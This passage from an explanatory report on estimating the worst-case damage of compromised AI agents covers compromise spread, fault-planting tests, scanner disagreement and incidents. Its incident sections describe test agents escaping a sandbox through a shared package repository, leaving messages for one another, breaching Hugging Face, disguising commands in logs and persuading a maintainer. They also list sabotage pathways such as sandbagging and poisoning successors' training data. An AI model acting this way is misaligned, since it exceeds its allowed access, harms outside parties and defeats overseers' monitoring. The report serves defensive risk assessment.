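The probabilities are that a contact delivers the harmful text, that the receiving agent acts on it, and that the compromise lasts in the new agent. Suppose each of the shop's copies contacts six others an hour and stays active for 20 minutes, so it makes two contacts. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the rate is 0.72 new compromises per copy, and the expected total is about 3.6 compromised copies, including the first. If a person took 30 minutes to stop each copy, it would make three contacts, the rate would be 1.08, and the compromise could spread through the fleet. Slower containment therefore increases both the damage each compromised copy does and the number of compromised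 copies.

An operator can count contacts in message logs and measure active time in drills. The probabilities depend on the model, the channel and the text, so the operator has to measure them by testing its own agents. Matsuoka proposes measuring each factor separately for every pair of agent classes in an isolated test environment, but has not done so. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem.

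Nagaraj and Lee cite a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) as a direct sign that persuasion could work between agents. Swapping the colours that marked good and bad news, without changing the stated probabilities, led language models to make plain errors in about a quarter of their decisions. This shows that presentation can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often one agent obeys another.

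Even a careful test may not show whether a compromise will die out or spread through the whole fleet. Suppose an operator observes 100 compromised agents in a test environment and they infect 90 others. The estimated *R* is then 0.9, and a single compromise is expected to reach 10 agents in total, including the first. If infections follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% range for *R* runs from about 0.71 to 1.09. At the lower end, a compromise reaches 3.5 agents on average, and at the upper end it can spread through the whole fleet.

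## Checking estimates against planted faults and real incidents

The shop predicts that a hijacked support agent could pay out at most 600 refunds in 20 minutes. A 601st refund within that time would refute the prediction. The figure assumes a compromise, so a year without one doesn't test it, and a few mild compromises test it only weakly. By the formula for clean test runs, ten compromises without a bulk export are consistent with a chance as high as 26% that the next compromise includes one, even if attackers never change their methods.

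When an observation exceeds the estimate, the assessor has to find out whether the calculation or an assumption was wrong. Suppose the shop's agent pays out 900 refunds. If it ran for 30 minutes, the limit of 30 refunds a minute worked, but the assumed containment time was too short. If it ran for 20 minutes, the refund system didn't enforce its limit. The shop needs a new estimate in both cases, but the problem to fix is different in each.

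An assessor can look for such errors before a real compromise by planting faults, comparing predictions with the results of attacks on a test copy, rehearsing recovery, or asking several people or programs to assess the same system independently.

### Planted faults

An assessor can test an estimation method by adding dangerous paths to a copy of the system and counting how many the method finds. Takashita tried this on a trading application with an AI component that must never place an order, move money in the simulated account used for practice trades, or change the user's own figures. The application's existing tests searched the component's source file for a list of forbidden words. Takashita's new check traces calls between functions and reports every dangerous function the component can reach.

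| Planted fault | Text search | Reachability check |
|---|---|---|
| Call the order function directly | Missed | Found |
| Call it under another name | Missed | Found |
| Call it through a helper function | Missed | Found |
| Place an order through an object of unknown type | Found | Found |
| Write directly to the practice account's file | Missed | Found |
| Expose an extra function to the user interface | Found | Found |
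| Open an outside web address while saving | Missed | Found |
| Start a command from the settings code | Missed | Found |

The text search missed even the direct call because its list of forbidden names was out of date. The list included a name that no longer appeared anywhere in the code and omitted the two functions that placed and sold orders.

The reachability check also found an unplanted error in the application's safety document. According to the document, the AI never bought anything without approval, but the component that monitors the market could buy on the practice account without waiting for approval. This behavior was harmless and intended.

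The check found all eight planted faults, but this is limited evidence that it would find others. If the eight were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of faults the check misses would be 31%. They were not, because Takashita wrote the application, the check and the faults. Someone who overlooks a kind of path when writing a check will probably also forget to plant a fault that uses it.

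Takashita also ran the check on a second application, a note-taking program that exposes 38 functions to its user interface. The check found that three of them could reach a dangerous operation, but after Takashita repaired two blind spots, it found 11. The blind spots involved two programming features that the trading application had never used, so no fault planted there could have revealed them. The repaired check may still miss other paths, so 11 may be too low.

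Software testers sometimes use planted faults to estimate how many real ones exist. If a check finds *s* of *S* planted faults and also finds *n* real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

*n* × *S* / *s*

If the shop planted ten dangerous paths and its assessor found eight of them along with four real ones, the estimated total of real paths would be 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so about one would remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. For the note-taking program, using the score from the trading application, the formula gives 3 × 8 / 8 = 3 real faults, but there were at least 11.

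The shop would learn most by planting one fault for each assumption in its record. In a copy of its settings, someone could apply the refund limit to each session instead of the whole account, let refunds include text, or leave a second credential where the agent can read it. The assessor should then repeat the estimate without knowing what changed.

### Predictions against test results

Attacks on a test copy provide another check on a static estimate. Let *P* be the set of effects the estimate predicts and *O* the set the tester observes. The estimate survives as an upper bound only if

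*O* ⊆ *P*

which means that every observed effect is among the predicted ones. An observed effect that is missing from *P* reveals a path the assessor overlooked. A predicted effect that is missing from *O* may be a false alarm, or it may be something that no attack attempted, so it doesn't justify lowering the estimate.

Reporting only the overlap can hide this difference. For example, PRISM's graph covered most of what agents reached in tests, but it had a few misses, so it was not an upper bound.

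Agreement between the estimate and the test result is also weak evidence if both depend on the same list. Suppose an assessor forgets to list the second credential held by the shop's agent, and the tester builds the copy from that list. The copy will lack the credential too, so the test result will match the estimate however many attacks the tester runs. The tester should build the copy from the agent's live settings.

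### Drills for stopping and recovery

The shop's refund figure assumes that a person stops the agent within 20 minutes. To test this, the shop could stage a harmless imitation of an attack without warning the staff on duty and time how long they take to disable the agent's credentials. If they took 26 minutes, the refund figure would rise from $120,000 to $156,000. One drill on a weekday afternoon would be weak evidence of response times at night or on holidays, so the shop should use the slowest time from several drills.

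Recovery software can itself cause damage. In a local demonstration, Jarmak stopped a worker process after it requested a change in an outside system but before it recorded the change as complete. One version of the recovery software sent the request again and reported success. A guarded version didn't resend it, left the task marked as unresolved and waited for someone to check. If the change were a refund, the first version might pay the customer twice. The demonstration doesn't measure how often recovery software repeats requests. The shop could run the same drill by stopping its agent in the middle of a refund, restarting it and counting the payments.

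An agent's effects can continue after it is stopped. When Takashita had a coding agent sort its own tools by effect, six of the ten classes left something that would survive a complete reset of the agent, such as a scheduled task, a sent message or a change to a code repository. Removing the agent's network tools would not have closed any of these six routes. Takashita did not observe a reset, so a drill should include resetting the agent and then checking for anything that still runs or that a new session would read.

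### Agreement between assessors and scanners

Two assessors who work separately can reveal an assumption that neither wrote down. If one reads the description of the shop's lookup tool and the other reads the server's settings, the first will report 600 records and the second 40,000. The disagreement shows which part of the system needs checking. If both had read only the description, both would have reported the wrong figure, 600.

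Automatic scanners can disagree even more widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from a public registry. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. One scanner, VirusTotal, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. Another searches for suspicious patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses a skill's instructions and the capabilities it declares.

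All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, which was only slightly more than chance would produce.

The scanners disagree in large part because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector also flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the registry called merely suspicious. Koc and colleagues explain that a SkillSpector warning often means that a skill has a substantial blast radius, not that anyone has abused it. A clean antivirus scan is therefore not a good reason to lower an estimate of what a hijacked agent could do.

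The study can't establish which scanner was right. The registry's verdicts came almost entirely from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they are not an independent standard. The study's team comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

People may not agree any better. When Li and colleagues had pairs of people judge plans for repairing an agent's damage, agreement was only slightly above chance. Before using a severity scale, the shop could have two people rate the same ten cases separately. If their ratings differ widely, a single assessor's rating depends as much on who the assessor is as on the agent.

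### A production database and its backups

Real incidents, which nobody designed, are useful for comparing what an assessor would have estimated before the incident with what the agent reached.

In spring 2026, a practitioner reported that a coding agent had deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. As Jarmak recounts, the backups were lost too, because the same credential opened both. The answer an assessor would have given beforehand depends on what they examined:

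| What the assessor examined | What the estimate would have included |
|---|---|
| The task the agent was given | Whatever the task was supposed to change |
| The agent's access to the database | The production database |
| Everything the credential opened | The production database and its backups |

An estimate of the damage after recovery would have been even less accurate, because it would have been based on restoring backups that the agent deleted along with the data. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, so responding in 10 minutes instead of 20 would not have reduced the loss.

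The account is the practitioner's own, and the public version doesn't reconstruct the instructions that led the agent to delete the data. These gaps make the agent's behaviour harder to explain, but they matter much less for checking an estimate of its reach. Jarmak points out that anyone with access to the system can test whether one credential opens both stores, whatever the agent was trying to do. According to Jarmak, the practitioner also asked how to separate destructive requests from legitimate ones on the same interface, and found no satisfactory solution except having a person approve every call. An estimate could have revealed the danger even though the platform offered no convenient way to remove it.

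### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

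The agents were working on hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, although it could install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran internally. An estimate based on this design would have listed the sandbox, the practice target and perhaps some wasted computing time. OpenAI reports that the agents reached much more:

| Whose system | What the agents reached |
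|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one machine; administrator-level access to a cluster of servers; production credentials; four private code repositories; some private data |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | The customer's own application, but not Modal's platform |
| A user of another, unnamed service | The user's account, which the agents used to store files |
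| OpenAI | Administrator access to the package repository and to a research cluster, and credentials for cloud services |

A more careful estimate would have included some of this. In May, the agents began leaving notes for one another in the package repository. OpenAI had given them a shared credential with write access, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. An assessor who treated shared storage as a link between agents, as the closure for a team requires, would have found that these supposedly isolated agents could communicate.

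Internet access is a less clear case. The agents' own connections were blocked, but the repository could reach the internet to download packages, and the agents used its flaws to send requests through it. An assessor would have included internet access if they assumed that a service acting for the agent might do anything its own network routes allowed, but not if they trusted the repository to work as intended.

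The systems at Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict. The agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and then used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. A list of OpenAI's permissions could not have included those credentials or flaws. An assessor who assumed internet access could have written, at most, that the agents might reach any outside system with an exposed credential or an undiscovered flaw.

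An assessor who asked what the agents had to gain would have had no reason to list Hugging Face as a possible target. METR concluded that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

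### Warnings before the break-in

By May 26, agents had used the repository to reach the internet, so the assumption that they were isolated was already false. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. What the team saw was enough to refute any estimate that left out the internet, more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

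People may leave agents running even after an alarm. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking exercises and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and a way into other systems. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A drill should therefore measure the time until someone disables the agent, including the time spent deciding whether to do so.

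OpenAI's first recovery didn't last either. On July 5, it took the damaged repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days it blocked the routes it knew about. The exercises resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, and containment began 12 days later, on July 20. An estimate that allowed 20 minutes, as the shop's does, would have been too short by a factor of more than 800.

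Some effects outlasted the agents that caused them. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository, and used them to create new administrator credentials. Stopping the earlier agents and revoking their credentials would not have prevented this, because the key material and code would still have been there.

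### How many agents joined, and how the account changed

Unlike some other measures of the incident, the known number of agents involved was far below a worst-case estimate. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these exercises. If all of them shared the repository, a closure would have linked them all, and a worst-case estimate would have counted every one as an agent that might join an attack. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts don't show that the worst case was impossible, because the board was only one of several channels and METR looked mostly at July 7 to 13.

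The known damage grew as investigators learned more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the company had not yet determined whether customer data was affected. OpenAI's August report added the private code repositories and the access to server clusters. Later, SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article drawing on NBC News, reported that Hugging Face had confirmed access to five customer datasets. Anyone who checked an estimate against the July disclosure alone would have compared it with too small a loss.

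Logs can also be misleading. METR found that agents had disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Records from the systems an agent entered are better evidence of damage than the agent's own transcripts.

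### Which cases an estimate could have caught

The incidents involve three kinds of damage. Some lay within permissions that the operator had knowingly granted. Some came from permissions that existed but that nobody had listed. The rest became possible only when software that was supposed to isolate the agents failed. A single incident can include more than one kind:

| What the agents reached | Kind of damage | Could a permission-based estimate have included it? |
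|---|---|---|
| The production database | Within granted permissions | Yes |
| Its backups | Unlisted permission | Yes, by checking everything the credential opened |
| Other agents, through the package repository | Unlisted permission | Yes, by counting shared storage as a link |
| The internet | Failed isolation | Only by assuming that the repository could be compromised |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Failed isolation | Only by assuming that the repository and the machines running it could be compromised |
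| Hugging Face's servers | Failed isolation | Only as part of "anything on the internet" |

The backups and the message board are the best evidence in favor of static estimates. In both cases, an assessor could have found the access involved by reading the settings or trying a harmless write, without guessing at undiscovered flaws.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. This incident probably belongs partly in the same group. A check of the live network settings can find a connection that an evaluation's designers believe they have closed, but a review of the evaluation plan can't. Such a check would show that the agents could reach outside systems, but not which organisations they would breach.

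Failed isolation is a harder case because the standard assumptions exclude it. The shop's definition leaves out attacks on the software that enforces its tools' limits, and Muruaga's proofs assume that such software works. An estimate for OpenAI's sandbox that made the same assumption might have been correct on its own terms and still have omitted nearly everything in the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a November 18 publication that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

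### Published incidents are a selected sample

Reported incidents can show that an estimate was wrong, but not how often estimates are wrong, because someone has to notice an incident first and the organisation involved usually decides whether to publish it. Leaks through an agent's normal tools are probably underrepresented, since an agent that emails out customer records may leave every system working, while a deleted database is hard to overlook.

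California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how many incidents may remain unpublished. In Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents. According to SGGP, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. These are allegations in a civil suit. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

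The published cases are also likely to be more serious than average. OpenAI's running log of such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the break-in as the most severe the company has identified. An average over published cases would overstate the damage a typical incident causes. This bias matters less for checking an upper bound, because the severe cases are the ones that could exceed it.

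Tests, unlike published incidents, have a known number of runs, so they can measure how often agents overstep. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most 16% of the runs included one. The frequency in those tests alone can't confirm or refute an estimate of how much damage the agents could do.

Conditions in the OpenAI tests also differed from ordinary use. The agents ran without the usual system prompts and without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Many worked on exercises that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The model behind most of the attack was an internal one trained for persistence and never intended for release.

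These conditions probably made the break-in much more likely. In an evaluation OpenAI built later, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and designed them with the incident in mind. Even if the reduction is real, it affects only how often an agent would try such an attack. An agent that did try from the same sandbox would have found the same repository, with the same flaws and the same internet connection.

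## Where worst-case figures mislead

Tests and real incidents can show that a worst-case estimate is too low, but not that it is useful. Even a valid upper bound may be a poor guide to which agents to allow or what to fix first.

### When every agent gets the top score

An agent that can run any command and open any web page could, in principle, reach anything connected to the internet, so every such agent gets the highest possible score. If a company scores 20 coding agents and all 20 get the highest score, it can't use the scores to decide which one to restrict first.

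This problem is likely to become more common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 tools on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because Stein could not see whether agents called the tools.

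Ranking the scores doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues label a repair's blast radius low, medium or high using thresholds that divide the scores from 50 past incidents into thirds. This helps an operator compare a repair with earlier ones, but repairs with identical scores get the same label wherever the thresholds are. A "low" label means only that most past scores were higher, so a dangerous repair can get that label if the earlier ones were dangerous too.

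A better approach is to fix an adversary, a time limit and a boundary, and compare designs under those assumptions. Suppose a company has two coding agents, both with a shell and open internet access. Agent A can read a file that contains the password to the production database. Agent B has only the password to a test copy. Over 20 minutes, counting only the company's own databases, they compare as follows:

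| What the attacker can use | Agent A reaches | Agent B reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tools and credentials | Test and production databases | Test database |
| Those, plus undiscovered flaws in any software | Test and production databases | Test and production databases |

The company can base its choice of design on the weaker attacker. It should still record the result for the stronger one, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously undiscovered flaws.

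Agents with access to the same things can also differ in how fast they can do damage. Shi and colleagues recommend reporting both the worst case and a rate, such as dollars per hour under stress, for what an agent spends on computing, storage and calls to other services. The shop's agent could pay out refunds at $360,000 an hour under its current settings, but at most $5,000 a day with the proposed cap. A rate is less useful for the leak, which can happen all at once.

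Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits: a sandbox around the agent's process, then restrictions on files, network access, call rates and spending. An assessor could calculate a separate worst-case figure for the failure of each layer, which would show how much damage the remaining layers prevent. Huang and Zhou note that tighter limits also make an agent less capable, so a comparison of designs should include how many of its tasks each agent can complete.

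### Large losses that are very unlikely

A blast radius leaves out likelihood, so a design with a larger blast radius can have a lower expected loss. Suppose the shop is considering two versions of its support agent. One keeps the current settings but answers only questions that staff type in. The other reads customers' emails directly, but its filter is fixed and its refunds are capped.

| Version | Worst case | Chance in a year | Expected loss in a year |
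|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings, questions from staff | $520,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $52 |
| Both fixes, emails from strangers | $11,000 | 1 in 10 | $1,100 |

The staff version has a worst case 47 times as large, but its expected loss is only about a twentieth as large.

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, criticises the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, takes up the argument and gives the "1% doctrine" as an example. This is the idea, usually attributed to the former US vice president Dick Cheney, that a government should treat a 1% chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty. Schneier has four objections:

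- Worst-case thinking considers only the costs of an action and ignores its benefits.
- It requires the person proposing the action to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
- It can support either side of a decision. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without one a country might run out of electricity.
- It rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in what they know with whatever they can imagine.

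Three of these objections apply directly to the shop. The $520,000 figure doesn't include the value of answering customers quickly. Nobody can prove that a language model will never be hijacked, so a shop that demanded such proof would never use an agent. Using employees instead also has a worst case, since a dishonest employee with the same access could leak the same 40,000 records. The fourth objection is weaker here because the shop calculated its figure from known settings, but it applies much more strongly to an entry such as "anything on the internet".

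Defenders of worst-case figures can argue that attackers who control the agent have no reason to settle for an average outcome, so the shop shouldn't discount the $520,000 just because milder outcomes are possible. This argument covers only the damage after a compromise, so the shop still has to consider how likely a compromise is.

Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius. But a larger blast radius can also raise the probability, because more valuable access attracts more attackers. If criminals learned that the staff version could open every customer record, they would have more reason to deceive or bribe a member of staff.

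Nagaraj and Lee also warn that there are few past incidents from which to estimate the probability, and that attackers work to make past estimates obsolete. They build it up from a chance *h* of a harmful action at each step:

probability = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Here *T* is the number of steps before someone reviews the agent's work. If *h* is 0.1%, the probability is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. This growth is slightly slower than proportional under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, although they describe it as faster. An error in *h* matters more, because at these lengths it changes the result by almost the same proportion.

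Another reply is that ruinous losses don't average out for the person who bears them. An insurer covering 10,000 shops like this one would expect to pay about one $520,000 claim a year, or $52 a shop. If the shop has only $300,000 in reserve, the same loss would close it before it could make up the money in later years.

If the staff version's probability of compromise is 1 in 10,000, the risk of closure is enough to justify the email version only if the shop values avoiding closure at more than about $11 million. Whether the shop can trust that probability matters more. The two versions have equal expected losses if the staff version's probability is about 1 in 473. To show with 95% confidence that the true probability is lower, the shop would need a record of about 1,400 years of operation by similar agents without a compromise. No shop has such a record, so the choice depends mainly on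 how confident the shop is that staff will keep attackers' text away from the agent.

The shop should therefore report the worst case and its probability separately, along with the probability at which its choice would change. A reader who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too low can then see how much higher it would have to be to change that choice.

### More capable models

A new model can do more damage than the old one with the same permissions. Stein attributes an agent's ability to pursue complex goals to its model and memory, not to its tools. Customer service agents on older models such as GPT-4 typically handle simple requests, whereas a research agent on Claude Opus 4.6 can make steady progress on a long project. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can without help find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating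 system and browser. An assessor who had left out such flaws because the old model couldn't exploit them would need a new estimate.

The effect of skill depends on how many steps the harm requires. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong evidence against harms that would require long, reliable execution while avoiding detection. The evidence was weaker for harms that could result from a single action. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and the agent cannot retry:

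| Chance that each step succeeds | Two-step leak | Twenty-step break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Upgrading the model makes the break-in probable instead of unlikely, but makes little difference to the two-step leak, because even the weaker model usually completes it.

The shop's figure depends less on the model, because its definition assumes an attacker chooses every call and supplies the necessary skill. Upgrading the model mainly affects test results and any routes the assessor excluded as too difficult for the agent.

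An agent's capability also depends on the software around its model, and Reid and colleagues point out that better harnesses get more out of the models they run. Agents may also create their own tools. In February 2026, Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of newly published MCP servers, up from 6% in January 2025. If an agent can write and run its own tools, an inventory of them can be out of date by the next task.

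Capability tests may not keep up with new models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company judged the model's capability mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. They may know the model well, but the sample is small and they work for its developer.

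Six cyber security agencies from five countries also warn, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that agents may behave differently during evaluation and may develop abilities their designers didn't foresee. Both possibilities make it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment.

An estimate should list every route the assessor left out because the agent seemed unable to use it, so that the assessor can recheck those routes first whenever the model or harness changes. The assessor also shouldn't assume that one model's results apply to another. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's comparisons, the combined success rate obscured the fact that all the harmful behaviour came from a single model. If a difficult route takes little effort to close, closing it is safer than relying on the model's limitations.

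### Harm that works through people

A permission graph for the shop's agent does not include what people do after receiving its emails. A hijacked agent could write to every customer in the shop's name and ask them to pay an overdue invoice into a new bank account. If 1% of the 40,000 customers paid $200 each, they would lose $80,000 in total. The shop's worst-case figure of $520,000 excludes this loss because its definition leaves out other harm from the agent's emails.

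Stein notes that a misaligned agent that can only read and analyse data cannot act on outside systems but can still deceive its users. Unintentional errors can also cause harm. The AI incidents that Trout and colleagues cite include an invented refund policy and cases of unauthorised legal practice. In such cases, the harm comes from what a system tells people, so removing its tools would not prevent it.

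An agent can also act through people who have permissions it lacks. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. They included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a project maintainer to approve a contribution. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. A list of their permissions might have included submitting code and sending messages, but not accepting the code, which only a maintainer could do.

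Bhushan calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than its task allowed. One proposed remedy is to require a verifiable record of who authorised each action. That would help against an agent that acts without approval, but not against one that persuades an authorised person to approve, because the record would then contain a genuine approval.

An assessor can include some of this harm by adding people to the graph. For each person who acts on the agent's output, the assessor asks what that person could do if they believed everything the agent wrote. Suppose a manager at the shop can approve refunds of up to $5,000 and handles one request a minute. If the manager trusted the agent completely, they could approve another $100,000 in 20 minutes. A careful manager would probably approve much less, but the shop can't count on that in a worst case, just as it can't count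 on the model to resist injection.

This method doesn't work for customers, because nobody can list everything that 40,000 people might do after reading an email. The shop can count how many people the agent could contact and describe a few plausible losses as scenarios, without presenting them as an upper bound. It could also limit the agent to replying to customers who had written that day, so that a fraudulent invoice would reach far fewer people.

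### Lower scores without less damage

When a company uses a score to decide whether to approve an agent, the team behind the agent has a reason to lower it. Some changes lower the score without reducing the damage:

| Change | Effect on the score | Effect on possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Split the shop's agent in two, with a shared folder | Each agent's own leak figure falls from $400,000 to zero | None |
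| Relabel four of the six high-risk tools an attacker can reach, out of ten in total, as ordinary | The share PRISM uses falls from 60% to 33% | None |
| Rate a database as easier to recover because it has backups | Muruaga's score falls from 0.88 to 0.64 | May increase |
| Hide most of a coding agent's tools until it searches for them | The number of visible tools falls from 143 to 43 | None |

These examples don't require bad faith. Backups are a sensible reason to rate a database as recoverable if the danger is deletion, but they don't protect against a leak. In the table, the irreversibility rating falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the database's score to 0.64. A sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.7 could then open a database that was previously off limits. A reviewer who saw only the lower score and the unchanged ceiling would think the system had become safer.

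An assessor can also get a misleadingly low score by checking at the wrong time. Takashita simulated a network of 16,384 points whose links took turns being open. At 93% of moments, no open link connected the two halves of the network, yet a defender would have had to block 8,192 links to keep them apart permanently. For an agent, the assessor should count every tool and credential the agent holds or can obtain during the period the estimate covers.

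Splitting an agent can reduce damage if software enforces the separation. In an example from the six agencies, an attacker takes over a customer support agent's scheduling component, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds because their environments are poorly separated.

The best check is to run the same attack before and after the change. If the shop's attack script still leaks 40,000 records from the split team, the score for the whole team should not fall. The shop should also report the number of records and the amount of money next to any score, since relabelling changes neither. Someone outside the group seeking approval should review the ratings.

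### Losses beyond the owner

An agent's owner usually starts a worst-case estimate by listing their own assets, but other people may bear the loss. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user lost nothing, so an estimate based on the user's assets would have been zero.

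The shop's estimate has the same weakness. It assumes that each leaked record costs the shop $10, but the customer's loss may differ. If customers lost an average of $50 each to fraud and wasted time, a full leak would cost them $2 million, almost four times the shop's own worst case. The shop should report outsiders' losses on a separate line. Otherwise, it might reject a safeguard that would save customers far more than it costs the shop.

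Some losses are beyond any one owner's control. Reid and colleagues expect failures at the scale of whole populations when agents interact on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. An owner can limit what its own agent does there, but controls on the wider system depend on shared rules and public infrastructure. Direct damage may also be a small part of the total loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. They think the largest risks will need special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer for AI developers or government support.

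Developers' risk reports use a different boundary. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, lists its eight pathways to such an outcome:

- holding back effort across safety research
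- sabotaging particular safety research
- hiding weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping from the company's control and operating alone
- running inside the company without permission for a long time
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

An asset list would miss much of the harm from a model that poisoned its successor's training data. The poisoning might cause no measurable loss that year, and stopping the model afterwards would not remove the poisoned data. The harm might come much later, through a different model, to people who had never dealt with the company.

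These reports assess risk, not blast radius, because they also consider whether a model is likely to cause harm and how well safeguards would stop it. They rate the overall risk in words. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Words avoid false precision when nobody has data on such catastrophes, but they don't show how much the risk has grown or how large the worst outcome would be. Outsiders can also do little to check the rating. For example, the public version of Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview omits some passages that the company's staff and selected outside reviewers can read.

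The six agencies' guidance relies more on limiting what agents may do. It recommends using them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the agencies' conclusion that combined risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as agents gain authority. An organisation can follow this advice without estimating how bad a catastrophe could be, but it still needs some idea of the damage a task could cause to decide whether that task is low-risk.

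Current practice seems to be moving in the other direction. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Under the agencies' advice, the shop would struggle to justify even its present support agent, which both has access to 40,000 customer records and can pay out money.
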